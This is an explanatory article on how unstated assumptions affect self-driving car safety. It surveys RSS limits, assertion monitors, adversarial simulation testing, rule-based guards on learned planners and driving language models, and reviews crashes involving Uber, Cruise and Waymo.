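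In 2019 Koschi and Althoff recorded how often this happened on four 17 km drives in and around Munich. The percentages appear to count each road user again at every planning step, and the new values include a small added margin.

| Assumption | How often the program changed it | Most extreme new value |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles accelerate or brake by at most 8 m/s² | 0.03% | 15.1 m/s² |
| Vehicles stay below 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% | 3.36 times |
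| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% | 6.8 m/s |
| Pedestrians accelerate by at most 1 m/s² | 6.91% | 7.4 m/s² |
| Cyclists stay on the lanes mapped for them | 31.07% | None |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these changes to measurement errors and incomplete maps. The 15.1 m/s² must be such an error, since it is far more than ordinary tyres can produce. False alarms like this make the car more cautious than it needs to be. In one case the map had no lane for a cyclist beside the ego vehicle, so the program kept only the acceleration limit. For a cyclist this is 3.5 m/s², which gives a circle of possible positions with a radius of 16 m after three seconds. The program also lacked the information that an oncoming car had to give way, and it found no safe path.

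### Finding out too late

Dropping a false assumption helps the car only from that moment on, and its fallback may still rely on that assumption. Stopping before the main road is safe however fast the other driver is going. But if the ego vehicle had already been halfway across, its fallback might have been to finish the turn, which it had checked only against a car doing 60 km/h.

Koschi and Althoff would have the car look for a new fallback and, if no manoeuvre can prevent a collision, switch to making the collision less severe. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that a car that switches too early prepares for an impact it could still avoid, while waiting too long leaves it less time to prepare.

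The program can detect that the assumption about cutting in is false only once another vehicle has started to move across. It then predicts that vehicle's movement in the new lane, and the ego vehicle tries to restore the gap. If there is too little room to do so and the vehicles collide, Koschi and Althoff hold the other driver solely responsible.

Runtime monitors that check the ego vehicle's driving have the same difficulty. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) turns overtaking rules from the British Highway Code into *assertions*, logical conditions that a computer tests repeatedly against data from a drive. Under Rule 163, drivers should not get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. The corresponding assertion is that whenever the car overlaps the centre line, the gap to that vehicle exceeds the car's thinking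 distance plus its braking distance. Other assertions cover earlier or later moments, for example that a car leaving a motorway has been indicating for the past five seconds.

Under Rule 163, drivers should also not assume that they can follow an overtaking vehicle, because there may be room for only one. Harper and colleagues wrote no assertion for this clause, since an outside observer cannot see what a driver assumes.

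Rule 162 requires the road to be "sufficiently clear ahead". In simulation, Harper and colleagues had a car pass a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another car approached at the same speed. They ran this three times, changing how far away the oncoming car was when the manoeuvre began, and compared each distance with the distance needed for relaxed, medium and aggressive overtakes.

| Oncoming car's distance | What happened | Relaxed | Medium | Aggressive |
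|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 m | Safe | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 58 m | Missed by less than 1 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 36 m | Head-on collision | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the medium version gave a sensible verdict every time, because it matched how the car actually drove. A monitor without access to the ego vehicle's plan must therefore use an assumption about that plan, and a wrong assumption causes false alarms or missed dangers.

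Harper and colleagues also applied their checks to a video filmed from a human-driven car that was overtaking on a road with a 60 mph limit. About six seconds into the manoeuvre, an oncoming car appeared from behind a dip and a slight bend, and all the checks failed at once. Normally they would fail one after another as two cars approach each other, first when the cars' stopping distances overlap and next when each car is within the other's stopping distance.

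The researchers' formula gives a stopping distance of about 71 m at 60 mph, the speed they assumed for both cars. The first check should fail when the cars are 143 m apart, 2.7 seconds before they would meet at constant speed. In the video, it failed when they were less than 71 m apart by the researchers' estimate, which leaves 1.3 seconds at most. The driver managed to pull back in, so the real speeds may have been lower. Rain and the small image of the distant car also made the checks return to "pass" for a few frames.

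The checks detected the danger as soon as the oncoming car was visible. The false expectation was that a road with no visible traffic was empty. Before the overtake began, a monitor could have caught this by comparing the length of visible road with the distance needed to overtake. Harper and colleagues say that the driver should have made this comparison. Checking what a manoeuvre depends on gives the car time to choose a different one before danger appears, when there may be time only for an emergency response.

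### Crashes the car could have prevented

Testers can use a simulator to search for such failures. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program controls the car's surroundings and tries to make it crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a car approaching a crosswalk. At each step, the program chose how pedestrians accelerated and how large the car's sensor errors were. It lost points for unlikely choices and far more for ending a run without a crash, so it learned to find the most probable crashes.

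Engineers learn very little from the failures that an adversary with this much freedom finds. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, where coming within half a metre counted as a failure, the search found 25 failures. In all of them, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

In a separate test with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues gave the program credit for a collision only if the car had failed to respond properly, as defined by RSS, for more than a set share of the run. Without this condition, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions the program found. In one, a pedestrian walked into the car's side as it passed. With the condition, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for someone who walked out in front of it, a fault that engineers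 can fix.

They also tried rewarding the program for finding failures unlike those it had already found. In the test with two cars, the leading car then braked too little for a pedestrian in 4 of the 25 failures, and the second car followed the first too closely in 6. The pedestrian still caused the other 15.

Testers can use RSS to judge a crash after the search has found it, and the IEEE 2846 assumptions to restrict the search beforehand. According to IEEE's outline of an annex, a tester takes one of the standard's scenarios, sets a range for each quantity and picks values within those ranges, excluding combinations that are physically impossible. For example, suppose a pedestrian's speed is limited to 2 m/s and acceleration to 2 m/s². Someone standing still may be moving at 2 m/s a second later, but not a tenth of a second later, so a sudden leap in front of the car is not a valid test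 case. The standard doesn't set a pass criterion, so the tester still has to decide whether a crash in a valid case means that the car failed.

### Testing an open-source driving system

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a more complete method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. It combines a test of basic skills, similar to a driving test, with long drives in simulated traffic.

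To test the skill of responding to a car that cuts in, the team took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. They calculated how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake in each possible case and compared that with how hard human drivers brake. They then tested cases of low, medium and high risk, leaving out the trivial ones and those they called infeasible. They ran each case three times, and if the ego vehicle collided even once, it failed the whole skill.

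*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Autoware.Universe passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. The table shows nine of the 14 skills.

| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0% |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0% |
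| Autoware meets a traffic light | 0% |
| Autoware turns left across oncoming traffic | 3% |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car joins the roundabout in front of Autoware | 46% |
| An oncoming car turns left across Autoware's path | 56% |
| An oncoming car strays into Autoware's lane | 71% |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |

Autoware did worst when other road users failed to give way or were somewhere they should not have been. Liu and colleagues found that when Autoware had priority, it did not slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. The software therefore behaved as if others would yield, whether or not anyone had written down that assumption. While turning left on a green light, however, it stopped and blocked the junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights.

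The simulated traffic is a good way to limit an adversary. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and the team adjusted these chances until simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan, roughly three times per million miles. Waiting for such rare crashes would take far too long, so the test makes dangerous mistakes more frequent and gives each resulting crash less weight. If drivers pull out in front of the ego vehicle once in 100,000 opportunities in real traffic but once in 100 in the test, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. A manoeuvre that people almost never make therefore adds almost nothing to the total, however deadly it is.

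Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware crashed an estimated once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues gave it the exact positions of other road users, so perception errors did not cause the crashes. They note that Autoware, a research platform, may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases on a test track at about 20 mph. The cases covered two of the skills that Autoware failed, handling a left-turning car and handling a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, since a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

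The skills test has its own unstated expectations. Liu and colleagues report 95% confidence in a pass, but they assume that a car that avoids a collision in one case will also do so in similar cases. One of their own findings casts doubt on this. At a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck when another car encroached slightly, but only if the two were in one particular relative position. Nothing hit anything, but tests on either side of that position could easily have missed the fault. (Autoware's developers have since fixed it.)

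### Just outside the assumptions

All these methods exclude some crashes, and critics can object that those may be the ones that kill people. A search that uses RSS excludes a crash with a child who runs out too late for the car to stop, even if a slower car would have stopped in time. The Michigan skills test leaves out infeasible cases, which Part I describes as unavoidable collisions but Part II defines as cases that need harder braking than the recorded human drivers achieved. A car with quicker reactions might avoid some of these collisions, but the test would not show this. Zhao and colleagues say that testers should confirm that any case they exclude as impossible really is impossible.

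Testers learn more by moving slightly past each limit and measuring how quickly the harm grows than by removing the limits, which would only bring back the pedestrians who walk into stopped cars. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, search for a related boundary. They score each simulated drive, positive if the car meets its safety requirement and negative if it does not, and look for scores close to zero. These are "glancing" cases, in which the car hits something at very low speed. The design has failed if such cases occur while everyone keeps to the assumed limits. If they begin only well beyond the limits, the difference is the car's safety margin.

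For example, suppose two cars pass a row of parked vehicles, one at 30 km/h and one at 50 km/h, and both makers assume that nobody will run into the road. Both cars pass every test that keeps to this assumption. Now suppose a person runs out at the worst moment, with the same 3 m of open road, response time and braking as in the earlier parked-car example.

| Speed of the hidden person | Impact speed for the car doing 30 km/h | Impact speed for the car doing 50 km/h |
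|---|---|---|
| Stays put | No collision | No collision |
| 1.8 m/s | 5 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 2.8 m/s | 18 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s | 27 km/h | 47 km/h |

If someone is walking fast, the slower car has almost stopped when it hits them, while the faster one could still kill them. Under RSS, neither car would be responsible, and a search that counts only the car's own faults would rate the two cars as equally safe.

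Testers can extend a limit like this only if somebody has thought of it. Nobody had anticipated Autoware's fault at the roundabout, and the team found it because the simulated traffic happened to produce the position that exposed it.

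## Does a system trained on driving data already hold these expectations?

Engineers can write down only the expectations they think of. Recordings of human driving contain many more, such as how cars drift before they change lanes and how people hesitate at kerbs. A neural network trained on the recordings can pick these up without anyone describing them. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, explain the simplest method, *behaviour cloning*. Engineers collect many pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a driver took in it, then adjust the network to make its average error as small as possible:

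average error = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(π(*s*), *a*)

Here *N* is the number of pairs, π(*s*) is the network's action, and ℓ measures how far that action is from the driver's, often as a squared difference.

Suppose the recordings show ten drivers passing the same row of parked cars, nine at 40 km/h and one at 20 km/h. A network trained to choose the single speed with the smallest average squared error will choose the mean, 38 km/h. If nobody ran into the road in any of the recordings, the training data contains no example of that speed being dangerous. The network then drives as if hidden people will stay where they are, even if no part of it represents a hidden person.

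Networks that predict how other road users will move pick up expectations in the same way. Suppose 10,000 recorded people stand at a kerb and only one of them walks 2 m into the road in the next second, while the rest stay still. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.2 mm of movement, which is effectively a prediction that people at kerbs stay there. Such a network predicts that cars will keep to their lanes for the same reason. A network that outputs probabilities can include the one chance in 10,000, but engineers still have to decide whether the car should slow down for it.

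If a regulator thinks 8 m/s² is too low a limit for the leader's braking, an engineer can change it to 10 m/s² and recalculate the gap. A trained network usually has no single number to change, so engineers have to alter the recordings or the training, then test the network again to find out what else changed. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) warns that a network may not learn what its designers wanted, because it learns from data and not from a formal specification.

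Hand-written software can have the same gap. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) make this point in *What's Really Different with AI?* with the example of a pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles. If nobody specified that hidden areas can contain people, the omission matters however engineers build the software. Only the remedy is specific to machine learning, where engineers might require training data with labelled hidden areas.

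### Hand-written checks on a learned driver

Engineers can leave a learned driver as it is and check its commands against stated limits. The idea is not new: *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists SafetyNet and InterFuser as earlier systems that check or constrain a learned planner with handwritten rules. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added such a check to TransFuser v6, a network trained to imitate expert driving. Their program, the guard, reads the network's detected objects, its map of the scene and its planned path, along with radar measurements. Five rules turn these into limits on the car's controls:

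- Brake for an obstacle on the planned path, using a stopping distance based on RSS.
- Keep to the speed limit.
- Stop at red lights.
- Yield to a pedestrian who is in the car's path or about to enter it.
- Do not steer so sharply that the tyres might lose grip at the current speed.

If a command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one. For example, if the network outputs half throttle and a rule requires at least 20% braking, the car brakes at 20%.

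Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in simulation on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. Both routes in a pair have the same road and the same kind of hazard, but one uses objects and layouts unlike those in the training data.

| Share of routes | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cleanly, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Completed cleanly, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
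| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The network's success rate fell by 23 percentage points when only the look and arrangement of the objects changed, so much of its skill with these hazards depended on how they had looked in training. Poor perception is probably not the whole explanation, because PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives exact information about the scene from the simulator, completed only 58.0% of the unfamiliar routes on the benchmark's leaderboard. A version of the hand-written planner PDM-Lite, which also receives exact information, completed 95.3%. The comparison favours the hand-written planner, however, because the benchmark's creators introduced that version and knew which hazards it would meet.

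The guard mostly replaced collisions with delays. In one scene, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, but radar detected the wall and the guard intervened. In another, the planned path led into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car until its time ran out, because it can restrict a command but cannot propose a different route. The success rates for the network alone come from the public leaderboard and those for the guarded version from the researchers' own runs, so some of the difference may come from the runs rather than the guard.

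The guard's rules also contain unstated expectations. For an oncoming vehicle, the stopping-distance formula leaves exactly enough room for the ego vehicle to stop and for the other driver then to brake to a halt at the same rate, which a sleeping driver will not do. None of the five rules makes the car slow down for a person who might be hidden behind a van, so whether it does still depends on what the network learned.

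Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) also describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths produced by the company's generative model. Arguing against systems that go directly from camera pixels to steering commands, Waymo (2026) calls its checking system "AI-based", so it is not a list of hand-written rules. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". An AI-based checker could do the same. It can still catch many errors if it tends to make different mistakes from the driving model, but it may also contain expectations that nobody wrote down.

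### Putting assumptions into the training

Engineers can also use stated assumptions to shape what a network learns. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines safety constraints during training with guidance while the car is driving. On the NAVSIM benchmark, it had 48% fewer catastrophic planning failures than the learned planner DiffusionDrive. The largest reported drop, more than 65%, was in failures to stay on the drivable area.

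*Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the rules more loosely. Hand-written risk formulas give absolute scores that depend on coefficients somebody chose. The researchers use such formulas only to label which of two risks is greater, and train the network to reproduce that order. This makes sense if the formulas rank dangers more accurately than they measure them. But a correct ranking does not determine how much room to leave. A network could correctly rank a 10 m gap as riskier than a 20 m gap when both are too short.

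SafeCast, the system by Liao and colleagues that predicts how other vehicles will move, adds RSS distances to the information its network receives. It works as follows:

1. The program takes three seconds of recorded movement for a vehicle and its neighbours.
2. It calculates lengthways and sideways RSS distances for each vehicle.
3. One part of the network processes how the vehicles influence one another, and another part processes their positions and RSS distances. Both add adjustable random noise to represent unpredictable behaviour.
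4. The network combines the results and gives probabilities for manoeuvres, such as braking or moving left, and for the positions that would follow.

The paper is inconsistent about the limits behind these distances. It describes the RSS settings as fixed when explaining the design, but when explaining the training, it says the program infers acceleration and braking limits from observed trajectories because they vary with the road, the weather and the driver. Limits inferred this way, like those from the Aachen campus, may be too low for an emergency.

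SafeCast predicts ordinary traffic well. On NGSIM, a set of American highway recordings, its typical error five seconds ahead was 2.89 m, compared with 3.40 m for the best earlier method tested. RSS seems to contribute little to this accuracy. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the network that processes positions and RSS distances, the error rose only to 3.02 m. Removing the part that considers several possible manoeuvres raised it to 3.70 m.

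Embedding the rules does not guarantee compliant predictions, though Liao and colleagues call them "inherently safety-compliant". Training rewards only agreement with the recordings, so the network can give the RSS distances little weight if that does not reduce agreement. In one example, the full version correctly predicted that a vehicle would stay in its lane, while the version without RSS predicted an unsafe lane change. But compliance may be the wrong aim for a prediction, because when a driver is about to cut in dangerously, the ego vehicle needs to predict that manoeuvre. A low average error does not show that the network would predict it, because such manoeuvres contribute so little to the average.

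### Models that reason in words

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in words. Most of these models learn from huge collections of text and pictures before they see any driving data, so they may already contain a good deal of common sense about balls, children and ambulances. Some also output a path for the car. NVIDIA says its model of this kind, Alpamayo, provides the reasoning that rare situations require. The company pairs the learned system that Alpamayo runs on with a separate, safety-certified system for perception and planning.

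*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can tell what matters in a scene. Suppose a car is approaching a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car on the right. The benchmark labels the light *active* because the car is proceeding because of it. The pedestrian is *dormant*, meaning they don't affect the car now but could by stepping out. The parked car is a *distractor*, visible but irrelevant. Questions about dormant road users come closest to implicit specifications, since they concern what somebody could do but is not doing.

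The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about street scenes in Boston and Singapore. Some were counterfactual, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. They put the questions to ten models made for driving and three general ones. The models were mostly from 2025, and all had roughly 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

| Model | All questions correct | Questions about dormant road users correct |
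|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| ImpromptuVLA (driving) | 69.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (general) | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | 36.9% | 30.7% |
| Average of all 13 models | 52.5% | 48.5% |

Random guessing would score 45.8% across all questions. Four models scored lower, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain their results. The program counted any answer it could not read as wrong, which may explain part of the shortfall. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 34 points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2, the model it is built on. Chembu and colleagues attribute such losses to driving training that rewards a model's reasoning for matching recorded paths. If they are right, training a model to drive can weaken common sense it already had.

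Larger models also make mistakes in this task. Claude Opus 4.6, a much bigger general model, drafted the descriptions of what affects what in each scene. Human reviewers had to correct 46% of them, most often because the draft gave a causal role to something irrelevant. Newer models may do better.

A model's correct answers are of little use if the car's path does not depend on them. Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's score on the questions and the error in its planned paths. This is weak evidence, because with only 13 models the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. In a more direct test, they replaced the models' written reasoning with statements calling for contradictory manoeuvres. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path regardless, although they tried this on only one scene.

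In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to make a model's statements about a scene improve driving. They kept a learned planner unchanged and had a vision-language model state facts about the scene. Extra training made the facts more accurate, but two learned components that read them gave no detectable benefit. A hand-written check that rejected or shortened paths contradicting the facts raised the driving score on a set of difficult scenes by 2.4 points. A control that altered paths in the same scenes without using the facts scored 2.0 points lower than the check, but this difference could be due to chance, so it is still unclear whether the facts make the car safer. The design lets an investigator trace each of the check's interventions to a stated fact, such as a pedestrian in the road.

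### Common sense as explicit rules

Before researchers turned to language models for common sense, some tried to write it down as rules. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) proposed that neural networks should recognise what is around the car and written rules should decide what to do. Its 35 rules are defaults with exceptions. For example, the car changes lanes to pass an obstacle unless the next lane is occupied.

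A small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign can make a network read it as 85. A human driver would know that 85 is implausible in a city. AUTO-DISCERN stores a reasonable maximum speed for each type of place and uses the lower of that speed and the number on the sign. Anyone can inspect these stored speeds, and an engineer can change them for another country.

The rule only partly fixes the error. If the reasonable maximum for a city is 45 mph, the car rejects 85 but may still drive at 45 where the limit is 35. Taking the lower number also doesn't help if the network reads an 85 mph sign on an open highway as 35, because the car then slows to 35 among much faster traffic. The rule also depends on detecting that the car is in a city, which may itself require a network.

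Kothawade and colleagues claim that the system will in theory never make a wrong decision, provided that its rules and inputs are correct, which is a lot to assume. They tested it on individual hand-labelled frames from recorded drives, so the inputs were much cleaner than a car's would be. In city scenes, it took 0.4 seconds on average to decide, and up to 0.9 seconds. They planned for it to make one decision per second, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m.

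Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020), in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*, wrote rules for what happens to things that disappear from view. In their example, the car in front turns right and hides a cyclist, who later reappears. Their program can keep track of both by assuming that the cyclist is behind the car, because it has a general rule that objects continue to exist when something hides them. This expectation is so basic that few engineers would think to list it. It helps only with people the self-driving car has already seen, not with a child who was behind the van all along.

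Kothawade and colleagues planned to connect their system to a driving simulator and then, with an industrial partner, to a real car. They also suggested a more modest use, in which rules cross-check a learned driver's decisions. Similarly, in the checks by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, rules limit the actions a network proposes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* goes further by replacing the learned planner with complete textbook planners, so researchers have not abandoned explicit decision-making.

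### Can anyone certify an expectation that nobody stated?

The best argument for learned expectations is that no written list can cover every situation. Koopman and colleagues could write a rule for a ball rolling into the street because they had thought of that case. A network trained on enough driving might also slow down for an ice-cream van or a school bus with its door open. But the Fail2Drive results suggest that it may do so only when the van looks like those in its training data. Driving data also contains few recordings of rare conditions, so a network that has mostly seen dry roads may leave the same gaps on ice.

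Those who want explicitly stated expectations reply that a safety case needs something an auditor can check. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, which found that about 40% of its software safety methods do not apply to machine learning. A proof also cannot use an expectation that exists only as a pattern across millions of network parameters. Testers can measure how often a network's predictions fail, but retraining may change any of those predictions, so evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

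This objection is decisive only where the car's safety depends on the learned expectation. Suppose a written rule limits the car to 30 km/h beside parked cars, and a network may lower that speed but never raise it. A child chasing a ball into the road is safer if the network detects the ball and slows the car to 10 km/h, but even if it misses the ball, the car stays within the limit that the auditor approved. Nobody has to certify what the network has learned about balls, although the company must still show that needless slowing does not create new dangers.

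Once a learned judgement can reduce a safety margin, it becomes part of the safety case. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes a check that becomes less strict when the learned driving policy is confident and stricter when it is not. In preliminary experiments on a one-tenth-scale race car platform, the check matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed check within the ODD, and outside the ODD it was as safe as the strictest one. But Mohseni and colleagues point out that networks can be wrong with high confidence, particularly when conditions differ from the training data. An auditor would therefore need evidence that confidence falls when the car meets something unfamiliar, such as an icy bridge.

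## What has happened when an expectation was false?

Self-driving cars have already met road users who did something the software did not expect, and investigators and companies have published accounts of what followed. A crash caused by a false expectation can look from the outside like one with a different cause. The car may instead have misperceived the scene, for example by taking a person for a bicycle, or perceived it correctly but broken a rule that its makers had written down. An expectation is at fault if the car perceived the scene correctly and a road user then did something the software treated as impossible or not worth preparing for. Engineers need to know the cause to choose the right fix, because a better camera, for example, does not correct a false assumption.

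Much of the evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers write and NHTSA publishes. They usually describe a defect in a few sentences. In the reports on the bus, the towed pickup and the school buses described below, the cause entry is empty or marked "not reported", so readers have to infer the cause from the description.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

Uber's test cars predicted how a detected object would move by giving it a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and then a goal typical of that class. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, had the goal of continuing along it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.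 The software could still predict from a person's measured speed that they would cross, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber car was approaching at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in automated mode, with an operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

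| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Continues along the next lane or stays still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
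| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Travels in the car's lane, directly in its path |

Whenever the program reclassified an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of which seemed to be crossing. The car was still more than 45 m away 2.5 seconds before the impact. It could have stopped in about 42 m within its braking limits, but the software had classified her as a bicycle and predicted that it would stay in the next lane.

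By the time the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it could no longer avoid Herzberg by braking within those limits. The car was designed to then hold back the brakes for one second, so that the system could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. If a collision was still unavoidable, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The car also limited how quickly its braking could build up, so even if it had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, or about 23 mph with the limit Uber adopted later.

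The design also depended on the expectation that the operator would be watching the road. But she was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its inadequate safety culture.

According to Fortune (2019), the NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The implied expectation that pedestrians don't jaywalk was false, but its effect on this crash is hard to separate from the faulty perception, because the car never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Instead, the software applied to her its expectations that unknown objects stay still and that bicycles travel along their lane. The company must have known that people jaywalk, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators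 that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

After the crash, Uber added crossing away from a crosswalk to the goals its software could assign to pedestrians. The revised software also kept an object's history when its class changed, and braked in an emergency without the earlier delay, even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised Herzberg 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. When tests on public roads resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators and was limited to 25 mph.

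### San Francisco, March 2023: a bus with two sections

An articulated bus has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, predicted the movement of such buses by assuming that the rear section would follow the front one. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car and then slowed down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which Cruise filed, explains that the car at first detected both sections, but the rear one then blocked its view of the front one. The software inferred that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

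The car correctly expected the two sections of the bus to move together, but it wrongly expected the front section to keep moving after it lost sight of that section. The software could have corrected this mistake by using the rear section's motion, since the front of a jointed bus can't keep driving away from a rear that is slowing down. Instead, it only inferred the motion of the visible rear section from the predicted motion of the hidden front section.

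Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that "the bus's behavior was reasonable and predictable" (Claims Journal, 2023). A release ten weeks before the crash had introduced the fault into Cruise's software. Two days after the crash, Cruise updated all 300 affected cars and determined that the same situation would no longer cause a collision.

### San Francisco, October 2023: a person under the car

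After a collision, a Cruise car would often pull over to get out of traffic. Cruise told NHTSA that the car's response depended on who else was involved, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but it assumes that nobody is under the car.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), according to Quartz, as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

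*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid the first impact, even though few drivers expect a person to be knocked into their path from the side. The software could not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit someone. That impending collision, like a ball rolling into the street, was a warning that a person might soon be in the robotaxi's path.

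The dragging involved faulty perception as well as a false expectation. The software lost track of the woman after the other car hit her. When the car began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that it had probably just run over a pedestrian, and it failed to detect her although her legs were partly in view of one of the car's cameras. A more cautious procedure could have prevented the dragging even with perception this poor. The same analysis suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should not move until a person at a remote centre confirms that it may. That person might well have noticed the problem, because *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately.

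Cruise stopped driving on public roads in the following weeks, amid allegations that it had withheld information about the dragging from regulators. Its recall covered 950 cars, according to NHTSA, and Krisher (2023) reports that the new software would keep cars stationary in similar cases. This is safer for anyone under the car, but it relies on drivers behind to notice that the car has stopped.

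### Phoenix, December 2023: a pickup on tow

A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the tow truck. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed by Waymo, describes a towed vehicle whose rearmost wheels point to one side. On a pickup facing backwards, those are the steerable front wheels, and their angle would have kept it from falling into line.

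A Waymo car came up from behind in the right-hand lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, the differences in speed were small, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led Waymo's cars to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. The cars had therefore detected the pickup, and the fault was in their prediction. Neither the filing nor Waymo's account describes the predicted movement. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck, or that it would drive off in the direction it was facing. In either case, a monitor that compared each prediction with the pickup's position a second later could have raised an alarm.

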